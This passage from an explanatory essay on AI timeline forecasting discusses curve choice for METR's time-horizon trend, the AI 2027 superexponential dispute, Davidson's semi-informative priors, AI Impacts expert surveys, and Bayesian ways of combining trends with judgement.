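Second, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, pointed to the long tasks whose human times METR has only estimated. Moss treated all the times as exact, so errors in them look like real differences in difficulty.

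This matters most at 80% success. If tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, the hard ones pull down the success rate on a randomly chosen task. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Barry's Bayesian model, which handled measured and estimated times separately, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The two reanalyses differ by a factor of about 20. Even so, the effect on dates is moderate, because an error in level amounts to a fixed number of doublings, and these don't take long on a fast trend. Moving from 50% success to Moss's stricter 80% measure delays the 125-year horizon by about one year on the quadratic curve and two on the straight line.

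METR also chooses a curve earlier, when it turns one model's passes and failures into a horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares the usual S-shaped success curve with 11 alternatives. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. In one test, changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success lowered the model's horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved its record. The few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, so it also fell slowly across the long tasks, where there are few results to correct it. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 1.5 corresponds to about two and a half months, far less than the gap between Moss's linear and quadratic forecasts.

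### Mixing two curves

Suppose a forecaster considers the linear and quadratic curves equally likely. Her combined distribution for the date D of a 125-year horizon takes half its probability from each. If the curves have means μ_L and μ_Q and standard deviations σ_L and σ_Q, the variance of the mixture is

$$\operatorname{Var}(D)=\tfrac12\left(\sigma_L^2+\sigma_Q^2\right)+\tfrac14\left(\mu_L-\mu_Q\right)^2$$

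The first term is the average variance within the curves. The second is the variance between the curves, which would remain even if she knew both curves' constants exactly.

A 95% interval of a normal distribution is 3.92 standard deviations wide. The 28-month linear interval therefore implies a standard deviation of about 7.1 months, and the 44-month quadratic interval implies about 11.2 months. The means, July 2032 and December 2029, are 31 months apart.

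The variance within the curves is therefore about 89 square months, and the variance between them is about 240, so 73% of the total comes from not knowing which curve is right. The normal approximation is rough here because the quadratic interval extends further after its mean than before it. Using the midpoints of the intervals instead of the means lowers the share to 67%.

The 95% interval of the mixture runs from roughly autumn 2028 to summer 2033, nearly five years, compared with 28 months for the straight line alone. The mixture's mean is in spring 2031, but this is a poor summary because the forecaster thinks the milestone will probably come well before or well after that date. Under the same approximation, the mean falls in a dip between two peaks, where the density is about a third of that at the later peak.

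By the same calculation, differences between the curves account for 58% of the variance at the one-month horizon. The target is closer to the data, so the curves have had less time to separate.

If she adds the S-curve with a 20% probability, she gives about a 20% chance that arrival never happens, which leaves the mean and variance of her arrival date undefined. She can still give quantiles, or state the probability of arrival by a certain year.

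### Where the weights come from

Bayes' rule shows how data should change the weights:

$$\frac{P(Q\mid \text{data})}{P(L\mid \text{data})}=\frac{P(Q)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid Q)}{P(\text{data}\mid L)}$$

Q is the quadratic curve and L is the straight line. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The second compares how well the two curves predicted the data. When they fit about equally well, the second fraction is close to 1, so the forecaster's final odds are close to her prior odds.

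If two people give the quadratic curve prior probabilities of 20% and 80%, and the data favour it by two to one, they move to 33% and 89% and still disagree widely. The forecast depends heavily on this probability. With the normal approximation used above, the chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 is 18% if the quadratic curve has a probability of 20%, 44% if it has 50%, and 69% if it has 80%.

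Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date and estimated that date from the data. The resulting distribution for the date barely differed from the prior because METR's results contained almost no information about it. A forecast from such a curve would therefore mostly have reflected his assumptions.

Equal weights are also a prior, and they depend on which curves are on the list. Someone who includes the straight line, the quadratic and the power law gives superexponential growth twice the weight of the straight line.

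### Choosing a start date

Many forecasters fit only an exponential and leave out the older models. Leaving them out is also a choice of curve, because it amounts to assuming that the trend broke and that the early slope has no bearing on the future.

The choice of starting year makes a large difference to the fitted trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on its new tasks, so the trend since 2019 uses their old estimates. The 95% interval for the 131-day figure includes neither 196 nor 89 days.

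Extending Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at each rate from its release in November 2025 gives the following dates.

| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

One reason to drop old points is that they measure something different. METR tested the earliest models mostly on tasks that take people seconds. The AI Futures Project gives less weight to models before GPT-3.5 for this reason, and thinks it is wrong to credit GPT-3 with an 80% horizon of even two seconds. A METR researcher replies in *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the slope is much the same. A crude check supports him. Joining GPT-2 directly to Claude Opus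 4.5 gives a doubling time of 163 days if GPT-2's horizon was half a second and 196 days if it was three seconds, and neither is close to 89 days.

A better reason to drop the older points is evidence from outside the chart that the process has changed. In late 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, to train models to reason at length. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for using the trend since 2024 but predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. If that explanation is right, it justifies dropping the older points, but it also limits how far anyone should extend the new trend.

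Steeper recent points don't by themselves show that the trend has changed. Any noisy series has stretches that run above its long-term rate, and a forecaster who picks the start date after seeing the chart can easily select one. In *AGI Progress Journal*, the blogger akimakimov got a doubling time of 45.5 days from the six months to February 2026. An interval calculated after picking the start date from the chart is too narrow, because the formula treats that date as fixed in advance.

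The faster trend could also be partly a product of the test. Tom Cunningham of METR points out that if METR has misjudged the lengths of the long tasks it never timed, it may also have misjudged the acceleration in 2025. Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores shows the same acceleration, but *General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the two measures could share a measurement error, in which case the index adds little support.

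Results that arrive after a forecast are better evidence, because nobody could have chosen the start date to fit them. METR reports that the longest horizon grew about sixfold in the roughly nine months after Kwa and colleagues published their suspicion of a speed-up, whereas a seven-month doubling time would have produced growth of 2.4 times. In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a best horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. These results favour the later start dates, though errors in the times of the longest tasks affect them too.

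### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply within two years. One of the models behind it extended METR's trend in 80% horizons to forecast when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The model gave 45% of the weight to a superexponential curve with d = 0.9, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

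The writer and computational physicist known as titotal criticized this choice in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The curve becomes infinite after T/(1 − d), here 45 months, whatever the starting horizon or target. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, about 36 doublings, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

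titotal also objected that the authors had fixed d at exactly 0.9, without explaining the value or allowing for any uncertainty in it. He then fitted two superexponential curves with three constants each to METR's 11 data points. One had steadily shrinking doublings and the other resembled the quadratic. They were almost indistinguishable over the past, but the first gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the second a horizon of a few months. By adding other defensible stories about which points to ignore and when growth might stop, he drew six curves whose dates for a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to never.

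AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many curves fit the data. It calls the apparent upward bend in METR's chart weak evidence for superexponential growth and relies mainly on two conceptual arguments.

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI better than people at every task, whatever its length, would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no task length at which it starts to fail. If developers build such a system with a finite amount of computation and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues made a similar argument in their original paper.

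The other argument is that later doublings depend on more general skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes, which a system does repeatedly within one long project. The authors expect progress on these general skills to carry over from one long task to another, so that later doublings need less effort.

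titotal doubts the second argument for current AI models, which learn from large numbers of examples, because there are far more examples of short tasks than of year-long projects. The first argument has a gap as well. If a system has even a small, constant chance per step of making a mistake it can't recover from, its success rate falls towards zero as tasks get longer, and its horizon stays finite. The authors reply that the measure is relative to people, who also make mistakes, and that an AI gets more time and computation on longer tasks. But even an infinite horizon in the end would not show when growth starts to bend. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, expects a substantial effect somewhere between horizons of weeks and months, and describes this as an intuition.

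He also tried to estimate d from his sense of how hard different projects are, without looking at what his answers implied for the forecast. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave about 0.93, and comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years gave about 0.7. The authors chose a median of 0.92 for their next model, partly because 0.7 fits the past badly.

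The authors respond to the nanosecond experiment by arguing that the ease of a doubling should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time. This moves the whole curve to the right. It is a reasonable defence of the curve, but it doesn't make the forecast less fragile. With d at 0.9, the original range of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time puts the infinite horizon anywhere from 25 to 90 months away.

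The authors conceded several errors. One was a bug in how the model calculated the speed-up from AI helping with AI research, and fixing it moved the median date nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together with a few smaller changes by the authors, moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors kept the superexponential curve, however, and now think they should have given it a probability of more than 45%. In a separate exchange, AI Futures Project agreed that exponentials are generally much more common, but defended an exception for METR's trend.

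Their next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, largely because they assumed a smaller speed-up from AI before that point. It still depends heavily on d. METR reports that changing d alone can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on its value. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives nearly the same range, 2028 to 2049, for the model, which has 33 constants.

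If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months if d is 0.9, after 56 if d is 0.92, after 90 if d is 0.95, and never if d is 1. A handful of noisy horizon estimates isn't enough to show which value is right, so someone has to choose d by argument.

### A curve that levels off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued for the opposite kind of bend. They fitted the saturating formula to 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. If they were right, the fastest gains, in minutes per month, were already over.

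The saturating curve fitted by Ge and colleagues had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours their curve because they fitted it to minimise squared error in minutes, the same measure used to compare the two. On that measure, errors for the newest models dominate the total. METR fits logarithms, so an error of a given percentage counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. The saturating curve also has three constants, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

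They also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, a system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. They prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points keeps growing rapidly until the last inflection point and then levels off. New techniques can therefore produce what looks like a single steady trend as long as they keep arriving. When they fit this model to METR's data, the inflection point for basic ability falls in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. They say that whether another equally important technique will follow is a question for people who know the field.

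Later models provide a test of the simpler curve. It is a saturating curve, so it reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which falls in June. The curve passes close to most of its recent data, with a typical error of about five minutes. GPT-5 came out two months later, in August, and METR put its horizon at 138 minutes at the time. The curve was lower in June than in August, and its ceiling is twice its June value, so the ceiling must be below about five hours.

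Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data. Its horizon on the same version of METR's test was 4 hours 49 minutes, roughly at that limit, though the interval ran from under two hours to over 20. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised GPT-5's horizon by about 55%. Raising the limit by the same percentage gives about seven and a half hours, well below the estimate for Opus 4.6.

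That estimate is uncertain. METR calculates 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 when it leaves out the publicly available tasks, and about 5 hours 20 minutes when it also corrects for noise in the task times. The lower figure would be below the adjusted ceiling. But METR thinks the model's high scores on the public tasks are genuine, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

The two-part model is harder to judge because its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results from before then could not be used to tell the two apart. The long-run line from Kwa and colleagues, which reaches one month in mid-2029, is at only about 2.6 hours in February 2026. Opus 4.6 was well above that line, even after allowing for the change of tasks, so its result counts against slow exponential growth as well as an early plateau.

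A forecaster who had given some weight to a ceiling of five hours should now give it very little. A curve with a ceiling of 100 or 1,000 hours would have predicted almost the same results up to Opus 4.6 as an exponential, so it keeps nearly all its weight.

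## Building a subjective distribution from analogous cases and expert judgement

Eli Lifland had to estimate d partly from his sense of how hard different projects are, because METR's data were not enough to determine its value. A forecaster can build a whole distribution from such judgements, using similar past cases and experts' beliefs. This method doesn't require a trend line, but the result depends on which cases she picks, whom she asks and how she words the question.

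### From a question to quantiles

She first defines the event so that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it had happened. "METR reports a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours" meets this standard. "AI transforms the economy" is closer to what most people want to know, but they could argue for years over whether it had occurred. One compromise is to name a judge, as in the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), where panel members estimated the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

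Next she lists reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to learn from. For AGI, these might include hard problems in computer science, inventions that automated many kinds of work, and ambitious goals that scientists set for their field. She should write the list before looking up how often the cases in each class succeeded. Otherwise she can choose the class that gives the date she already had in mind, much as a forecaster can choose a start date after seeing METR's chart.

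The forecaster takes a base rate from each class of analogous cases, such as the share of projects that succeeded within 50 years. The count has to include failures. A list of famous inventions gives far too high a rate, because few people remember failed projects.

No past case matches AGI closely, so the forecaster adjusts each base rate for the differences and writes down the direction and size of every adjustment. She may move the date earlier because of the number of people working on AI, and later because the goal is so broad. A critic who rejects one adjustment can then remove it and keep the rest.

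She then turns her view into quantiles, starting with the tails. She picks an early date by which she thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and a late date by which she thinks it has a 90% chance. To test these dates, she imagines that AGI has arrived by the early one and tries to explain how, then imagines that it still hasn't arrived by the late one and tries to explain why. She chooses the median last, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it and give ranges that are too narrow.

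Finally, she checks her numbers with equivalent bets. Suppose she has given a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. She imagines two tickets for the same prize. One wins if AGI arrives by that date, and the other wins if she draws a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 25 of them red. If she would rather have the AGI ticket, her credence is above 25%, and she increases the number of red balls until she has no preference. She must receive the prize on the same day whichever ticket wins, and it must be worth as much to her in a world with AGI as in one without it, which might not be true of money.

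### A base rate for something that has never happened

Base rates are hard to apply to AGI because nobody has built it, so the record contains only failures. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report written for Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk, offers a way to combine that record with reference classes. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human.

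Davidson treats each year of AI research as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. Let p be the probability that a forecaster would have given to success in the first year, before seeing any results. After n years without success, her probability for the next year is

$$P(\text{next year}) = \frac{1}{1/p+n}$$

The formula works as if she had already seen 1/p imaginary attempts, of which one succeeded. Every real failure adds one more attempt to the total. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure together gives the probability of success within the next m years:

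$$P(\text{within } m \text{ years}) = \frac{m}{1/p+n+m-1}$$

Historians usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2025 the field had gone 70 years without producing AGI. The table shows the results for different values of p, with the last column giving the probability, judged from the start, of 70 failures in a row.

| First-year probability p | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years | Chance of 70 initial failures |
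|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 1/50 | 0.8% | 7.8% | 41% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 59% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 81% |
| 1/1000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 93% |

The first row is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It represents complete ignorance, since it treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any attempt. For AGI, that implies a 50% chance of success in 1956 and a 91% chance within the first ten years. Few ambitious research projects succeed that quickly. Seventy failures have lowered the estimate a lot, but because it started so high, the ten-year chance is still almost five times as high as with p = 1/300.

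The two forecasts use the same evidence, so the gap between 12% and 2.6% comes entirely from the prior. The seventy failures are evidence against Laplace's version, because they are 57 times as likely under p = 1/300 as under p = 1/2. But they are too few to decide between more sensible values of p. They are only 1.6 times as likely under 1/1000 as under 1/100, while the ten-year chances differ by a factor of six, so the forecaster has to choose p on other grounds.

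### Davidson's four reference classes

Davidson uses reference classes to choose p. To convert a base rate to p, he sets n to zero in the second formula and solves. If a quarter of comparable projects succeed within 100 years, for instance, p is about 1/300.

| Reference class | Suggested value of p | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible but ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | most informative |
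| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. His cautious estimate allows for the failures missing from the list. For the second class, he assumes two transformative developments in all of history, and AGI must be less likely in a given year than a transformative development of any kind. The third class is a check on the method, because if he gave every ambitious technology a high value of p, he would be predicting several transformations per decade.

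The mathematical conjectures have the best data, because AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measured how long they took to resolve. Davidson trusts this class least, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The class he considers most relevant has weaker data, so no single class gives him a good base rate.

Davidson chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, without using a formula to combine the classes. He thought reasonable people could differ from his individual numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

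The estimate also depends on how effort is measured. Davidson got a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 with p = 1/300 per year. His central estimate rose to 8% when he counted growth in total research effort instead of years, and to 15% when he counted growth in the computation used to develop AI. Researchers and computation were both growing quickly, so by those measures each coming year would contain many more attempts than an average past year. Moving the start of the record from 1956 to 2000, about when computing power comparable to a brain became affordable, made less difference, raising the estimate at p = 1/300 from 4.2% to 4.8%.

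His final distribution was a weighted average of several such versions, including a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. He set the weights by intuition.

| Davidson's 2021 results | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The method deliberately leaves out evidence of how close AI is to AGI. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. The omission matters more now and may instead make the probabilities too low. For example, the rise in METR's time horizon since GPT-4 would not change the calculation. Davidson meant the result to be a prior, which a forecaster would then update on such evidence.

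A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the framework, called it useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" and so no sensible first-trial probability. The objection is strong against Laplace's version, in which redefining a trial as a month instead of a year raises the chance of AGI in the first decade from 91% to 99%. Davidson avoids this by choosing the first-trial probability to match a probability over a longer period, such as 10% in the first 20 years. Shorter trials then get a smaller probability, and the forecast stays almost the same. His assumption that every year has the same chance of success is less realistic. He compared it with only a few models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence, and after a few decades the annual probabilities agreed within a factor of two.

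### Drawing a curve through three answers

A reference class or an interview usually gives only a few quantiles, so someone has to draw a curve through them, as Epoch AI did with Karnofsky's numbers. For example, the Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. AGI here means AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

The gamma and lognormal distributions are two common choices for such a curve. Both start at zero on a chosen date, rise to a peak and have a long right tail, although the gamma can also start at its highest point and fall. Each has two adjustable constants, so it usually can't pass exactly through three points. The table shows the closest fit of each curve to the blogger's answers, with time counted from the start of 2026 and "by 2027" read as "by the end of 2027".

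| | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 | 90% quantile | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 25% | 50% | 75% | – | – |
| Gamma | 24% | 52% | 73% | mid-2060s | 2% |
| Lognormal | 23% | 55% | 72% | mid-2090s | 9% |

The curves differ by at most about three percentage points at the dates the blogger mentioned, but they diverge widely after that. Their 90% quantiles are about 30 years apart, and the lognormal gives four times as much probability as the other curve to arrival after 2100. Both curves also put the highest probability per month in the first months of 2026, which the blogger never claimed.

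Although the computer chose the constants by a fixed rule, this isn't a fitted distribution in the sense used for METR's trend, because the three inputs are beliefs. A good fit shows only that the curve reproduces those beliefs, not that they are right. The blogger attributes the probability after 2045 partly to the possibility of being "fundamentally wrong about everything", which gives no reason to choose either curve. The remedy is to ask for more quantiles, especially in the tails, and to show the results for more than one family of curves.

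The choice of curve matters less for the middle of a combined forecast from a large survey. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* replaced gamma curves with flexible ones that match every respondent's answers exactly, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. All 2,778 participants in the 2023 round had recently published at leading AI venues.

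Each participant gave three pairs of dates and probabilities for a milestone. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs, then averaged everyone's cumulative probabilities at each date. The survey's headline result is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Many individual medians are decades away from that year.

The survey asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence), and when they will be able to do the same for every occupation (full automation of labour). Both questions are about feasibility, whether or not anyone adopts the machines. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports the survey's fourth round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

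| Survey round | High-level machine intelligence, 50% year | Full automation of labour, 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The gap between the columns was still 56 years in the latest round. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. One possible reason is that respondents consider several specific jobs, including one they expect to be among the last automated, before they answer the question about all occupations. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption.

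The format of the question also has a large effect on the answers. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to give a date for each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and the other half a probability for each of three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. In 2023, the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups held different views, so most of the gap must come from the format. The headline year of 2047 combines answers from both formats, and a survey that used only one would have reported 2040 or 2057.

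These effects make the level of the forecast less trustworthy than the direction in which it changes between rounds. AI Impacts has kept the questions nearly the same, so a consistent bias would largely cancel out in comparisons between rounds. The size of a shift can still be misleading. From 2022 to 2023, the 50% year moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years earlier for full automation, but only one year earlier on average for 32 narrower tasks such as folding laundry. This is probably partly because the average curve for a distant event is nearly flat around its 50% point, so a small rise in probability moves that point by many years.

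The 2042 result comes from 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Portfolio reports a possible bias in the other direction, because researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. The answers also predate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

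In a newer survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 as the date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median probability that it arrives before 2100 was 80%. Someone who gave both answers would put a 40% probability on AGI by 2050, so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. The newer survey therefore doesn't give an earlier date than AI Impacts' survey. The two surveys don't show that anyone has changed their mind, because they define their milestones differently (AGI and high-level machine intelligence) and the newer panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists.

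### Interviews, questionnaires and the choice of experts

Energy researchers have studied the design of such surveys for longer, because governments often ask experts what solar panels or reactors will cost. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence in Their Judgments About Future Energy Technologies* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2017) combined 16 studies in which 169 experts forecast the 2030 costs of five energy technologies. Experts who answered in person gave wider ranges and more optimistic best cases than those who answered online or by post. Academics and public-sector experts generally gave wider ranges than people in private companies.

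An interviewer can ask what would have to happen for a cost to fall outside the stated range, which may explain why interviewed experts gave wider ranges. AI Impacts uses an online questionnaire, so its respondents' individual curves may be too narrow. But the energy studies compared different experts in different projects, who forecast costs that were still in the future, so the comparison could not establish which ranges were more accurate.

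Engineers know their technology well but may overlook the laws, markets and public attitudes that affect its progress. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a protocol to address this, in which technical experts and specialists in policy and technology adoption take turns, with each group revising its judgements in light of the other's. In a pilot, forecasters who were briefed on these factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help. The pilot tested only the briefings, not the full protocol, and wider ranges are an improvement only if the unaided ranges were too narrow.

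Experts can also contribute without making forecasts. An engineer may have little idea what a reactor will cost in 2040 but can say how complex the design is and how much it must change from site to site. An analyst can then use past technologies with similar ratings as the reference class and look up how quickly their costs fell. For AI, experts might rate how cheaply developers can test a new model or how much of its work a computer can check. Past technologies with comparable ratings are difficult to find, and for AGI, Davidson's count of two transformative developments suggests that there may be very few.

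### One expert's doubt and disagreement between experts

An average of experts' curves combines the uncertainty within each curve with the disagreement between them, as the mixture of linear and quadratic trends did. Suppose one expert centres her distribution on 2030 and another centres his on 2045, both with a standard deviation of three years. The equal mixture has a mean of mid-2037 and a variance of 9 + 7.5² = 65.25, so its standard deviation is 8.1 years. Two experts who agreed completely, both centring on mid-2037 with a standard deviation of 8.1 years, would produce a mixture with the same mean and standard deviation.

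In the first mixture, neither expert considers 2037 likely, and 86% of the variance comes from their disagreement. Finding out which expert has the better argument could therefore reduce the standard deviation to three years. In the second mixture, both experts consider 2037 the most likely date, and neither could learn anything from the other that would narrow the forecast.

A published survey curve usually doesn't show this difference. Grace and colleagues plot a random sample of individual curves behind the average to show how widely people disagree. They also draw a 95% confidence interval around the average. That interval narrowed between 2022 and 2023 only because more people took part, and they warn readers not to interpret the narrowing as agreement. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* shows the difference by plotting a separate median and approximate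 interval for each of 15 forecasts, most of them from named individuals.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to hold a broad distribution. When two people are equally well placed to judge, each should expect the other's judgement to be better about half the time. A narrow distribution gives almost no chance to dates that equally capable people consider likely. Ord adds that individual forecasters are already very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and is known for expecting AGI soon, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

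Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because forecasters mean different events by AGI. They need a common definition, since a broader distribution would preserve the confusion. But experts also disagree about clearly defined events. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

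Ord's argument also assumes that the people who disagree are about equally reliable. If one of them has a much better record on similar questions, the others have less reason to expect to be right half the time. But few people have a long record of forecasting AI, and none has a record of forecasting AGI's arrival, so ranking them confidently by reliability would be hard to defend. The argument is therefore strong against anyone whose range covers only a few years.

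Expert judgement is much less helpful in deciding how broad the distribution should be. A forecaster who averages published views may count the same doubt twice, since many authors have already widened their ranges to allow for one another's views. Agreement can also mislead. If ten people all rely on METR's chart, they share its errors, so their similar dates are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Some forecasters avoid part of this problem by stating a distribution close to the one they held before deferring to anyone else, which gives others a more independent opinion to combine with their own.

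## Combining the trend with judgement

A forecaster who has fitted METR's trend and also worked out her own beliefs has two distributions for the same date, and they rarely agree. She can combine them at any of four stages, and the best one depends on what she knows that the data don't show.

| Method | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement as a prior on the curve's constants | She trusts the shape of the curve and has outside evidence about its slope | Leaves out doubt about the shape |
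| Judgement as weights on several models | She can list the plausible models, but the data can't decide between them | The result depends on which models are on the list |
| Pooling finished distributions | She has other people's forecasts but not their working | She can't see which evidence the forecasts share |
| Adjusting the output by hand | The model omits something that she can name but can't put into a formula | Nobody else can check the size of the adjustment |

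The mixture of a linear and a quadratic trend was an example of weights on several models.

### A prior on the slope

For an unknown constant b, such as the slope of the trend, Bayes' rule is

$$p(b\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;p(b)\,p(\text{data}\mid b)$$

The symbol ∝ means that the forecaster scales the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the prior and the evidence from the data are both bell-shaped, the updated estimate is a weighted average:

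$$b_{\text{new}}=\frac{b_0/\sigma_0^2+\hat b/\hat\sigma^2}{1/\sigma_0^2+1/\hat\sigma^2}$$

Here b₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and b̂ and σ̂ are the fitted slope and its standard error. The more precise estimate gets more weight.

Suppose that before seeing METR's results, a forecaster expected 1.8 doublings a year, or one about every 200 days, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fit to five models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, gave 2.42 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.17. Combining the two estimates gives her prior only 10% of the weight and moves the central date for a 167-hour horizon from late December 2027 to late January 2028.

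The prior matters far more without GPT-4. The slope fitted to the four remaining models is 3.04 doublings a year with a standard error of 0.58, so the prior gets 58% of the weight. The combined slope is 2.33 doublings a year, which moves the central date from mid-2027 to early February 2028. With the prior included, dropping GPT-4 changes the central date by less than two weeks instead of six months. The 95% interval for the doubling time shrinks from 66 to 687 days on the four models alone to 119 to 230 days.

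The prior has taken over the job that GPT-4 did in the five-model fit, which was to rule out extreme slopes. The narrower interval is therefore only as good as her reasons for choosing 0.5. With a standard deviation of 1, the prior would get 25% of the weight, and the doubling time would be 134 days instead of 157. (The formula also treats the standard errors as known, which flatters the data a little when there are so few points.)

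### Pooling two finished forecasts

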